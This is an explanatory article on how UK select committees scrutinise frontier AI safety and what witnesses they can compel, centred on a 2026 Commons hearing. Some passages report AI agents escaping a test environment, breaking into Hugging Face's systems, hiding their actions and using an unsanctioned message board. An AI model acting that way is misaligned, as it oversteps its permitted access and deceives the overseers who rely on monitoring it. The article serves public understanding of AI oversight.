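# How UK parliamentary committees scrutinise frontier AI safety, and what they can compel

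## Select committees and the UK's approach to frontier AI

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs, peers or both, which Parliament appoints to examine and report on a government department or subject. Over the past three years, several select committees have considered the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the BIST Committee), chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, has gone furthest. It held a hearing with former and current employees of the leading developers on 13 October 2026, and published a report with recommendations to the government on 18 November. On 4 December Anthropic, one of those developers, refused to hand over an unredacted report.

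How much such a refusal matters depends on what else the British state can require of an AI company. As of December 2026, it can require very little on frontier safety. No statute covers the subject, and the government body that tests the models does so with the developers' permission. Parliamentary questioning has therefore taken on part of the role that a regulator would have in other industries.

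### What a select committee is, and what it is not

Most select committees exist under standing orders, Parliament's own rules, and continue from one parliament to the next with new members after each election. According to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*, only backbenchers may sit on them. This excludes ministers, whips and ministers' parliamentary aides, but not former ministers, and many chairs have served in government. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats as the committee's members. Because Labour MPs hold a majority, ministers in the Labour government cannot easily dismiss the committee's criticism as party politics.

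Bill committees, unlike select committees, go through proposed laws line by line and can amend them. Many parliaments give that job and the scrutiny of government to the same committees, but Westminster separates them, as the Hansard Society notes in *Select Committees* (2019). As a committee, the MPs who spent the autumn of 2026 learning about frontier AI can only recommend a bill on it and could not amend one.

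An all-party parliamentary group has less standing than a select committee. It is an informal association of MPs and peers with a shared interest, it has no powers over witnesses, and an outside organisation often runs it. The Big Innovation Centre, a think tank, runs the group on AI. The centre's *AI Cybersecurity and Data Privacy* (2025), which covers one of the group's meetings, lists the centre's chief executive as the secretariat. A statutory public inquiry has stronger powers than any select committee. Its chair, often a judge, can order people to give evidence on pain of criminal penalties under the Inquiries Act 2005. But a minister decides whether to hold an inquiry and sets its terms of reference, whereas select committees choose their own subjects.

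The Commons and the Lords divide select committee work between them. UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, an official guide, describes a Commons committee of up to 11 members for each government department, which examines the department's spending, policies and administration. Other Commons committees cut across departments. Lords committees do not shadow departments. Some cover a broad subject permanently, and others examine a single issue and finish within a year. Joint committees draw members from both Houses, and one of them, the Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR), has worked on AI. The difference between the Houses mattered in 2026, because a Commons departmental committee depends on a department that the Prime Minister can abolish.

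### The stages of an inquiry

A committee begins an inquiry by choosing a subject, sometimes in response to the news and sometimes as part of a planned programme. The Business and Trade Committee (as the BIST Committee was called until September 2026) chose seven priorities for 2026 after a year of hearing from 250 witnesses in public and 750 in private, according to its press release on Wired-Gov.

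The committee then usually publishes terms of reference and invites written evidence, which comes from academics, companies, campaign groups and members of the public. The committee invites some of them to an oral evidence session, or hearing, where members question witnesses, usually in public and with a transcript. Afterwards the members agree a report, generally by consensus, though UK Parliament's guide to inquiries notes that they sometimes have to vote. Chairs seek unanimity because a report backed by every party is harder to dismiss.

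The Lords Communications and Digital Committee followed this order in its inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It took written submissions between July and September 2023, as techUK, an industry body, records in *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, and published its findings the following February. No rule requires this order, though. The BIST Committee began its inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance with a hearing, issued its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the next day, and published a report five weeks later. It could move that fast partly because it already had evidence from an earlier inquiry, the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), which had finished taking evidence in July with a panel of three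 ministers. The November report draws on that inquiry too. The committee describes the report as the first in a series, and issued a new call for evidence alongside it, on a global convention on AI safety.

The last stage is the government's reply, which it has undertaken to give within two months of each report where possible. The Institute for Government observes that replies often take longer. On the normal timetable, the response to *Guardrails for growth* is due by 18 January 2027.

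Recommendations do not bind the government. Ministers may accept them, reject them or say that they are still considering them. The government has undertaken to reply but has no legal duty to do so. The committee can publish the government's reasoned reply, criticise it in a further report, call ministers back, or seek a debate in the House.

A general election can interrupt this scrutiny at any point, because Commons committees cease to exist when Parliament dissolves and their unfinished inquiries stop. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (SITC) published its report on AI governance in May 2024, weeks before an election. Its chair at the time, Greg Clark, had to address his call for action to "the next government", in a press release reposted by Wired-Gov.

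### Frontier AI, and the law that does not yet exist

Frontier models can do a wider range of tasks than older software. One model can write programs, summarise case law and look for weaknesses in a computer network, and nobody, including its developer, has a full list of what it can do. Models at the frontier become ordinary within a year. Models also increasingly work as agents, carrying out a task set by a person over hours or days with little supervision. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), described the results of government tests in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to the Commons on 7 September. The length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

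The statement followed a summer of incidents. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes the best known, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, reached the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took steps to hide what they had done. Narayan asked MPs to consider that all the incidents arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately lowered, and argued that existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented them. That is a fair point about these failures, but it also implies that highly capable models had been running without adequate controls, and no British law required such controls.

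Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models, and that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, contained a similar pledge. Rough found that the government had introduced no such legislation by mid-October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to address illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by then. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament, would tighten the rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers. Ministers describe the bill as dealing with organisations that might be attacked, not with how developers train or release models. When Byrne wrote in September to ask about regulation, Narayan (2026) replied that the full range of interventions remained under consideration.

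The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI) instead of a statute. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it in 2025. Its staff test advanced models before and after release, work with developers on security, and give ministers evidence. AISI is not a regulator and cannot demand access to a model or order a developer to fix or withhold one.

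Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through voluntary pre-release tests, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. A regulator with legal powers but without AISI's technical staff might well have found less. The weakness of the voluntary arrangement is that a developer, or the developer's own government, can change its mind about cooperating.

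In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official defended the request to Politico by saying that these were American companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had by then withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Access stopped and resumed because of decisions made in Washington, and British officials had no legal means of insisting on it at either point. The government was still relying on requests at the end of November,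 when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, as the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

This is why a parliamentary hearing matters more for frontier AI than for aviation or medicines, where a regulator can inspect a product and ground or withdraw it. At a hearing, elected members can question a company's representative and put the answers on the public record, alongside testimony from former employees. A committee cannot inspect a product or take it out of use, and it has far less technical knowledge than AISI. It has a formal power to send for persons, papers and records, but committees mostly rely on goodwill and on witnesses' concern for their reputations.

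### The committees that have examined AI

Parliament's interest in AI predates the current models. The Lords appointed a one-off Artificial Intelligence Committee in 2017, which reported the next year and then dissolved. Because that committee no longer existed, the Lords Liaison Committee had to hold the 2020 follow-up session on its recommendations, which is listed in Parallel Parliament's *Select Committee Inquiries*. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported next, in the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee thought the government of the day had taken too narrow a view of AI safety and was neglecting the opportunities, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). In 2025 the JCHR opened a wider inquiry into human rights and the regulation of AI, of which frontier safety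 is only one part.

In the Commons, SITC was the obvious committee to cover frontier AI as long as there was a science and technology department for it to scrutinise. It was still working on AI safety in early September 2026. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face incident in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the government still thought the companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient. Within a fortnight, the committee had lost most of its remit.

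The Commons Liaison Committee consists mainly of the chairs of the other select committees, and it questions the Prime Minister. Byrne used its session on 30 November to press Burnham on AI, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read aloud from a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. He also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which, unlike a select committee, is a group of ministers who take decisions together and is not part of Parliament.

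### The reorganisation of 2026

Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and promptly abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had held responsibility for AI and for AISI since 2023. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, divides its work among three departments:

- The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI.
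- The former Department for Business and Trade took science and innovation, and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).
- An expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service.

Ministers argued for the change on the grounds that technology is not a separate sector and that AI strategy belongs at the centre of government. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, Dunlop calls the change a mistake. She argues that DSIT could consider AI as a whole, whereas the AI minister now has duties in two departments and three departments must coordinate. Onwurah had to address her letter to Narayan at both the Cabinet Office and BIST, which supports Dunlop's point about the minister's split duties.

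Commons committees are organised around government departments, so the House had to reorganise them as well. *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), published by Research Agenda the day before the vote, described the changes MPs were due to agree on 14 September. The Business and Trade Committee would become the BIST Committee. SITC would become the Science and Technology Committee and, as before DSIT existed, its official remit would cover only the Government Office for Science, the small office that supports the government's chief scientific adviser. The change went through, and the committee's page for its work on the reorganisation, *Machinery of government changes* (2026), carries the new name. On 15 September the committee questioned six outside witnesses on the consequences of DSIT's abolition, one of which was that the committee no longer had a department to scrutinise.

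The BIST Committee has taken the lead on frontier AI, but its formal remit is the BIST department and its public bodies, and AISI now sits in the Cabinet Office. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee usually scrutinises the Cabinet Office, but its main concerns are the constitution and the civil service. So far this mismatch has not prevented the BIST Committee from securing witnesses. The witness list for its 13 October hearing, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), includes AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, Cat Little, and a director general from BIST. Committees can usually report on matters beyond their immediate remit, and Narayan answers for AI in both departments.

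## How a hearing is prepared and run: the session of 13 October 2026

The BIST Committee spent four weeks arranging its hearing of 13 October 2026, which lasted an afternoon. The agenda named eleven witnesses in three panels: former insiders and researchers, then staff from four AI companies, then officials. The committee had decided beforehand who would answer whom and told the companies what sort of questions to expect.

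### What prompted it

SITC took up the summer's incidents first. The House of Commons published Chi Onwurah's letter of 4 September about the Hugging Face break-in. In it, she noted that OpenAI's agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and asked how confident the government was in developers' own safety evaluations. She requested an answer by 18 September, but by then Byrne's committee had taken over the subject.

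Narayan had told the House on 7 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported cases of AI agents taking consequential actions that their operators had not intended. AISI, the government's own testing body, would therefore appear before the committee with an incident of its own to explain.

Two days after the statement, news broke that a researcher had left Anthropic on safety grounds and accused the company of gambling with people's lives (Koopman, 2026, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*). The researcher, Jacob Coxon, then told the BBC that people inside AI companies were "genuinely frightened" and that there was a strong chance everyone could die in the immediate future if development kept up its pace. *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) noted that other figures in the industry disputed this.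 A resignation is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is, because it shows only what one well-placed person believes. It is better evidence that a company's staff disagree about safety, which a committee of MPs is reasonably well equipped to ask about.

On 15 September Byrne wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, calling him to give evidence on 13 October. The letter cited Coxon's resignation and warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. The next day he wrote to Narayan about regulation. He also told Koopman that the UK had no safeguards to stop a company from ignoring safety warnings and releasing a dangerous model, and that voluntary self-regulation was unlikely to be sustainable. The chair had therefore given his own answer to the hearing's main question a month before it took place. Chairs are politicians and aren't expected to be as reticent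 as judges, but Byrne's stated position is relevant when reading his account of what the companies said.

The committee also invited Coxon, though he was not on the agenda for 13 October. On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council at a hearing with a similar mix of witnesses. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former insiders gave warnings and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was. Anyone preparing questions for the Westminster session had eight days to study those answers.

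### The invitations of 22 September

The committee announced the invitations to the companies and published the letters three weeks before the hearing. Publication puts some pressure on the companies, because they would have to decline publicly. Some press coverage made the letters sound stronger than they were. *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) used "summoned", which implies a formal order, although the committee had only invited the companies. The difference matters a great deal if a witness doesn't attend.

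The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) also set out the questions that members might ask:

- Should companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or should the law require testing before release?
- Do companies accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents? The committee's examples were deceptive behaviour, models getting round safeguards, unauthorised replication (a model copying itself without permission), and signs that human control may be failing.
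- What stops competition between companies or countries from becoming a race to the bottom on safety, and which international requirements should be compulsory?

All three questions are about what the rules should be, rather than what happened inside a particular company on a particular date or what a particular model can do. A head of policy can answer them. Three weeks' notice has the drawback of letting the witness agree a line with colleagues in California first, but it also makes it harder for the witness to plead ignorance or promise to write later.

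The purpose of the session changed between the invitation and the hearing. In September the BIST Committee described it as part of its work on the UK's economic strategy for AI, but the agenda for the day listed it under a new inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance. Because that inquiry opened with the hearing, the committee had not first asked the companies for written evidence on its terms of reference. Members could draw on the earlier inquiry's evidence, the companies' public statements and press reports, but they had no set of written answers from the four companies to check their oral evidence against.

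Narayan, the minister, replied to Byrne's letter on 23 September. He welcomed the planned hearing, denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and enclosed an article he had written for The Times as a statement of the government's approach. He said he looked forward to meeting Byrne in October. He was not among the witnesses on 13 October, so civil servants had to explain the government's position to the committee.

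### Briefing, private meeting and the division of questions

Each Commons committee has a small staff of House officials, led by a clerk. Before a hearing, the staff usually write a confidential briefing for members, with background on the witnesses and suggested questions. Members can use, rewrite or ignore the questions. The briefing matters more than usual for a subject like frontier AI because few MPs have worked in the field.

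The BIST Committee met in private at 1:15pm in the Grimond Room of Portcullis House and opened the meeting to the public at 2:00pm. Committees normally use this private time to go through the briefing, settle any other business and agree who will ask what. The chair usually opens the questioning, and each member then takes a topic.

This gives every member a part and makes it likely that the committee will cover its list, but it also interrupts lines of questioning. UK Parliament's transcript of a 2023 SITC session, held the week after the Bletchley Park summit, shows an example. A witness had just raised the possibility that AI could help people build biological weapons, and the wider damage it might do to society. The chair thanked him, said that colleagues would come on to some of that, and went back to asking what the summit had achieved. A barrister would probably have asked more about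 biological weapons, though the chair may well have been right to keep to the plan.

Each member has little time to question witnesses. Eleven members attended the Business and Trade Committee's session on AI and the workforce on 16 June 2026, and seven attended on 8 July. If eleven members share an hour equally, each has less than five and a half minutes for both questions and answers. With seven members, each has about eight and a half minutes. A member who gets an evasive reply has time for perhaps one more attempt before a colleague takes over.

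The number of witnesses also affects the pace. In June, a panel of four witnesses received 13 numbered questions, while in July three ministers received 43. The comparison is rough because the sessions differed in length and purpose, and transcripts do not always number follow-up questions separately. But it fits the usual pattern of these hearings. A member often puts one question to all four witnesses on a panel and hears four answers, while exchanges with ministers are shorter and more pointed. The first two panels on 13 October had four witnesses each.

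### The first panel: former insiders and researchers

Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler had both worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, and Adler is co-founder and chief scientist of Guidelight AI Standards. Aengus Lynch, whom the agenda described only as an AI researcher, had done safety research with Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, had earlier been chief scientist at AISI, so the panel had some knowledge of the government's testers as well as of the companies.

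Kokotajlo made headlines by telling MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high" and that companies were building increasingly powerful models without knowing how to control them (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He said he had resigned from OpenAI because he came to believe it would not behave responsibly in creating superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at virtually every task.

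His other claims were narrower and more useful to a committee. He said he had felt pressure to "mince" his words in public, and that OpenAI had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Informed people disagree about whether the industry's appetite for risk is catastrophic, but OpenAI could confirm or deny that it blocked a particular paper, since there would be a draft, a date and a manager who made the decision.

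Adler said there was resistance within OpenAI to describing its technology as dangerous, and pointed out that the danger does not depend on the label. He acknowledged that the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024. This concession was significant because Kokotajlo had left earlier the same year, so both men's direct knowledge of OpenAI was about two years old, and the company had released several generations of models since. Coxon could have spoken about Anthropic as it was in September 2026.

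According to Koopman, one of the former OpenAI researchers also told MPs that an Anthropic employee put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at five per cent. The remark is second-hand. It might be accurate, and five per cent would be alarming if so, but MPs could not ask the employee what the figure referred to, what period it covered, or how they had arrived at it.

The committee called the former employees first so that it could put their evidence to the companies straight away. This order is a crude but quite effective substitute for cross-examination, because a company's representative cannot respond with a general reassurance when a former employee has just made a specific allegation in the same room. It is less fair to the former employees, who spoke before hearing the companies' evidence and had no second turn in the timetable to correct it.

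The order of witnesses also influenced the news coverage. City AM published its story, which led with Kokotajlo, at 3:49pm, when the companies' session was scheduled to run for another ten minutes. Reporters on a deadline tend to write up the first striking thing they hear, and the committee's running order made it likely that a critic would say it.

### The second panel: the companies

Each company sent a senior member of its policy staff. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, a Conservative peer who had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street. OpenAI sent Tom Duff Gordon, who holds the equivalent post there. Meta sent Rob Sherman, its vice-president for global policy, and Google DeepMind sent Owen Larter, a senior director who works on policy.

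Members put the first panel's evidence to the company witnesses and asked how they work with AISI, according to the BIST Committee's announcement the next day. In the announcement, Byrne, the committee's chair, said MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules needed to keep people safe, but he did not say which companies disagreed or about which rules. "Disarray" could mean an open quarrel over whether the law should require testing before release, or four people giving different answers about what an incident report should contain. Byrne had already said that self-regulation was unlikely to last, so his description warrants some caution.

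Disagreement is unsurprising because the companies have different things to lose. Meta, for example, has published the weights (the numerical values that let anyone run a copy) of many of its models. A developer cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them, so a rule about what must happen before release burdens a company that publishes them more than one that keeps its models on its own servers and can withdraw them. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", as Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, later reminded the committee.

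Byrne presented the disagreement as a danger, but it might also help a government that wants to legislate. A united industry can tell ministers that a rule is unworkable, and officials outside the industry struggle to prove otherwise. If one of four leading developers says in public that it could accept mandatory incident reporting, the other three have to explain why they could not. The government gets this benefit only if members get each company to answer the same question clearly and the chair stops witnesses from answering a different one.

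*AI giants face UK parliament over safety and regulation* (Smith, 2026) reported the companies' appearance alongside a warning from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that the misuse of AI could threaten national security. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, gave his annual threat update on the day of the hearing. He described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons, and the committee later cited the speech in its November report. These warnings did not come from a witness, but they meant that on the evening news the companies were answering the head of MI5 as well as their former staff.

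### The third panel: AISI and senior officials

Henry de Zoete appeared with Cat Little, permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones, director general for science, innovation and growth at the BIST department. Jones was among the staff with knowledge of the subject who had moved there from DSIT, which no longer existed. She had held the same title at DSIT, and in November 2024 she gave evidence to the Lords Science and Technology Committee with the then Secretary of State.

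The most important admission from this panel was that the government had still not decided how or when it would act on AI safety, according to Byrne's account of what officials told MPs. Narayan had made much the same point in more comfortable language in his letter three weeks earlier, when he wrote of keeping the full range of interventions under consideration. That phrase could be read as a sign that a decision was close, but this is harder to believe now that senior civil servants have confirmed that there is no decision and no date.

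Members could not get much further than that with civil servants, who speak for ministers and cannot announce a policy that ministers have not adopted. A permanent secretary will rightly decline to say whether the government should have decided by now.

De Zoete was in a more awkward position because AISI had only just regained early access to American models, and that access depends on the companies' consent. If he had told MPs that a company's testing was inadequate, or that its representative had just described its work with AISI too generously, he might have damaged the access his staff need. The BIST Committee observed in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Because AISI gave evidence last, members could ask the one public body able to check the companies' account whether it was accurate. But AISI had a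 strong reason to be tactful in public, and members might have learned more from it in a private session, which committees can also hold.

### Transcript, corrections and follow-up letters

Parliament broadcasts public hearings on its website, and the recording of this one was available the next day. Transcripts take a little longer. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2026) lists the three ministers' evidence of 8 July as published on 13 July, five days later.

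Witnesses may make minor corrections to the transcript. *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024) records the chair of the Lords Science and Technology Committee telling the minister in November 2024 that the session was being broadcast live and that he would receive a full transcript for any minor corrections. Witnesses can correct a misheard name or figure, but a witness who regrets an answer has to write to the committee, which can publish the letter beside the original. The recording also remains, so witnesses gain little by trying to improve their words afterwards.

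Each question in the transcript has a number, which reports use as a reference. The November report cites questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23 to support its statement that frontier AI is advancing faster than the ability to manage its risks. Numbering continues throughout an inquiry and restarts with the next, so these low numbers most likely come from the first panel on the afternoon of 13 October. If so, one of the report's central claims depends on what the former insiders and researchers on that panel told MPs.

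The committee uses letters to pursue matters that a hearing has no time for. The BIST Committee announced on 14 October that it intends to keep the inquiry open, return to unanswered questions and test what companies and officials tell it against independent evidence, and it plans to write letters steadily as it does so. On 27 November, for example, Byrne wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full text of a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had allowed METR to see internal data, and the published version of the report had redactions.

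White replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She declined to supply the missing passages, saying they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. In the letter, Anthropic broadly accepted METR's conclusions that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty. White also conceded that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work.

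Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title. He accepted the case for not publishing the material, but argued that a committee could still receive it in confidence, and asked for it by 11 December. The exchange had taken a week and produced a more exact technical statement than a head of policy could be expected to give from memory. The weakness of written exchanges is that the company has time to choose every word, and a member who spots a gap in the answer must write again and wait.

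### What an hour with four witnesses can establish

With four witnesses in an hour, each has fifteen minutes, including the members' questions. In a public inquiry, counsel may question an important witness for a day or more, with the witness's emails and minutes to hand, and can return in the afternoon to a morning answer that seemed wrong. Neither the MPs nor the companies' former employees had documents like these on 13 October.

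Kokotajlo alleges that OpenAI stopped staff from publishing research. To establish this, an investigator would need to ask him which research was stopped, who stopped it, what reason they gave and whether he kept a copy. The investigator would then ask OpenAI for its record of the decision and question the manager responsible. OpenAI might have had a respectable reason, such as that the work would have helped others build something dangerous, or it might have wanted to avoid embarrassment. At a hearing, members can put the allegation to Duff Gordon and record his answer. If he says he was not involved and does not recognise the description, they will have two accounts and no way to choose between them that afternoon.

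The choice of company witnesses made this harder. The companies sent policy staff, who were well placed to say whether their company would accept a law, which was mostly what the committee had said it would ask. But they were the wrong people to explain why an agent got out of a test environment, how the company found out, or what its monitoring misses. Three of the four witnesses on the first panel were technical researchers by background, so anyone comparing the two panels might wrongly conclude that the critics understood the technology and the companies did not, even though the companies employ many of the leading experts in the field. A committee can ask for a named engineer or head of safety, but it would have to persuade the company to send them and prepare members to follow the answers.

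Committees could have lawyers question witnesses. In 2012 the House allowed this for the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a joint committee that examined the banks after the interest-rate rigging scandal. Using counsel takes time, money and a decision by the House, and it suits a commission with a few long investigations better than a departmental committee with a dozen subjects. A day of expert cross-examination on the monitoring of AI agents would establish more facts than questioning by MPs, but far fewer people would watch it. MPs also ask questions that their constituents would ask, in language the public can follow, and the authority of a hearing comes from their being elected.

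The New York City Council offers a rough test of how much the British arrangements are to blame, because it has different rules and powers. Gioino reports that its members still got no estimate of the risk from any of the four companies. This may be partly because the companies do not know. If nobody has a reliable way to calculate the figure, more time with a witness would not produce it, although it might get the witness to say so.

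Still, the hearing added to the public record. Two people who had worked at OpenAI described, under their own names, pressure to soften what they said about risk. Within hours, four competing companies faced those claims together, which no British regulator had the power to make them do. Officials admitted that the government had no decision and no timetable, and ministers would now have to answer questions about AI safety with that admission on the record.

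The committee agreed its report on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing. Two of the report's main themes, testing before release and mandatory incident reporting, were already in the questions announced on 22 September, and both are on the BIST Committee's list of gaps in the UK's framework. This suggests that members used the hearing to test and document a case they had already sketched. Protection for whistleblowers is also on the list but was not among the announced questions, so it is the most likely example of something the committee took from the witnesses.

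## Whom a committee can require to attend

The four AI companies sent witnesses on 13 October at the BIST Committee's request. If one had refused, the committee could have ordered almost anyone in the UK to attend, apart from ministers, MPs and peers, but not anyone in California. For three of the four developers, this means a committee can order the head of the London office to attend but not the chief executive.

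### The source of the power

Committees have a power "to send for persons, papers and records". No Act of Parliament created it. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, the power is inherent in Parliament as a sovereign body, and the House of Commons delegates it to committees.

The Commons delegates its power over witnesses to departmental committees in Standing Order No. 152. UK Parliament's *Select committees related to government departments* (1979) collects the versions of this order since June 1979, when the House set up the modern system with twelve committees. MPs have rewritten the list of committees many times, usually because a prime minister reorganised departments, but the words that grant the power were the same in 2022 as in 1979. Every committee on the list has the power in full. In the 2022 version, the Science and Technology Committee had no department to scrutinise but had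 the same power as the Treasury Committee. The same should be true of SITC now that it has lost its department.

The order appoints each committee to examine the spending, administration and policy of a government department and its public bodies. An AI company is neither, so it might argue that a committee has no grounds to summon it. Two senior Commons officials took the opposite view in UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts* (2019), the transcript of a hearing before the Committee of Privileges, which investigates alleged contempts of Parliament. Mark Hutton, the Clerk of the Journals, said that committees have always interpreted their own remit. John Benger, the Clerk of the House, cited the collapse of the retailer BHS. Its former owner, Sir Philip Green, eventually gave evidence to the Work and Pensions Committee, which is credited with securing £350 million for the company's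 pensioners. A committee studying AI policy can justify calling developers even more easily, because British policy on frontier safety depends almost entirely on what those companies agree to do.

Erskine May, the standard manual of parliamentary procedure, describes the power to send for persons as "unqualified". The Conservative MP Eric Forth quoted the passage to the Speaker in a point of order recorded by UK Parliament (2002), and added that members of the Lords were among the very few people exempt. The manual makes exceptions for the privileges of the Crown and of peers, and for the rights of the Commons. The Crown's privileges protect ministers, who attend by agreement.

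The Lords official Christopher Johnson said in UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts* (2021), a later hearing in the same Privileges Committee inquiry, that the House of Lords had given its committees the power to summon witnesses only in 2008, largely to match the Commons. He said that no Lords committee had issued a summons since then, and that hinting at an unspecified sanction had been enough to bring in reluctant witnesses.

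Under the 2017 edition of the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*, a joint committee such as the JCHR has only the powers that both Houses grant it, and it follows Lords procedure unless its terms of reference provide otherwise. Lords procedure sets a stricter test for a summons than Commons procedure does. The *Companion* reserves a summons for a witness who has refused repeated invitations and whose evidence is vital to a current inquiry.

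### From a first approach to a formal order

Most witnesses attend by invitation, without a formal order. Committee staff contact the person or their office, find out whether they are willing and available, and send an invitation. According to Erskine May, committees often keep their formal power in reserve while the clerk issues an informal invitation. Witnesses who come willingly are more likely to be helpful, and inviting them avoids testing what happens if someone ignores an order.

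If the witness declines, the committee can order them to attend, but the chair cannot do so alone. The chair signs the order, which gives a date and time. It goes to the witness by registered post, or a member of the staff of the Serjeant at Arms, the officer responsible for carrying out the orders of the Commons, delivers it by hand.

If the witness still doesn't come, the committee has to turn to the House, which can order the person to attend once the committee reports the refusal, as Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* explains. In 2018, Dominic Cummings, the former campaign director of Vote Leave, declined an invitation to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's inquiry into fake news, and the committee then formally summoned him, according to the Hansard Society. When he still didn't attend, the House ordered him to. He ignored that order too,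 and the House admonished him.

The House can also use an older method, a warrant from the Speaker, which the Serjeant serves on the witness. According to a parliamentary briefing quoted in the Electoral Reform Society's *Inside the funny world of ‘contempt of Parliament’*, this was last used to summon witnesses in January 1992, when the sons of the newspaper owner Robert Maxwell were reluctant to discuss the management of pension funds.

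Formal orders to attend are still rare, but they have become more common. Benger told the Privileges Committee in 2019 that there had been one summons in the Commons between 1992 and 2007, and 11 or 12 since. He estimated that there were about 3,000 witnesses in each session of Parliament. He attributed the increase in summonses partly to more assertive committees, whose chairs the House now elects, and partly to witnesses who had gone from being confused about their obligations to openly defying them.

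City AM's word "summoned" overstated the September letters to the AI companies. The same story, by Koopman, also said that Byrne had "invited" senior representatives, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used that word too. The letters asked the companies to confirm by 29 September that "an appropriate representative" would attend, whereas an order would have named a person and told them when to come. A company that declined would not have disobeyed an order. The committee could have reported a refusal to the House as a possible contempt only after it had agreed and served an order and the witness had failed to appear.

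Committees probably benefit when people mistake an invitation for a summons. At the 2021 hearing, Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, said he suspected that most people who receive a request to give evidence think they have to go. A company with a legal department is unlikely to make that mistake. Its lawyers may also know Benger's view that even a real summons is misleading, because it sounds like a court's but ignoring it may lead to no more than published criticism.

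### People in the UK and people abroad

Hannah White of the Institute for Government says the Commons power to require attendance covers witnesses within the UK, except the Crown and members of the two Houses. Under a matching rule in the Lords *Companion*, a committee can invite people outside UK jurisdiction to give evidence but cannot compel them. The power depends on where the person is, so a committee could compel an American living in London but not a British engineer who has moved to San Francisco, unless he comes back.

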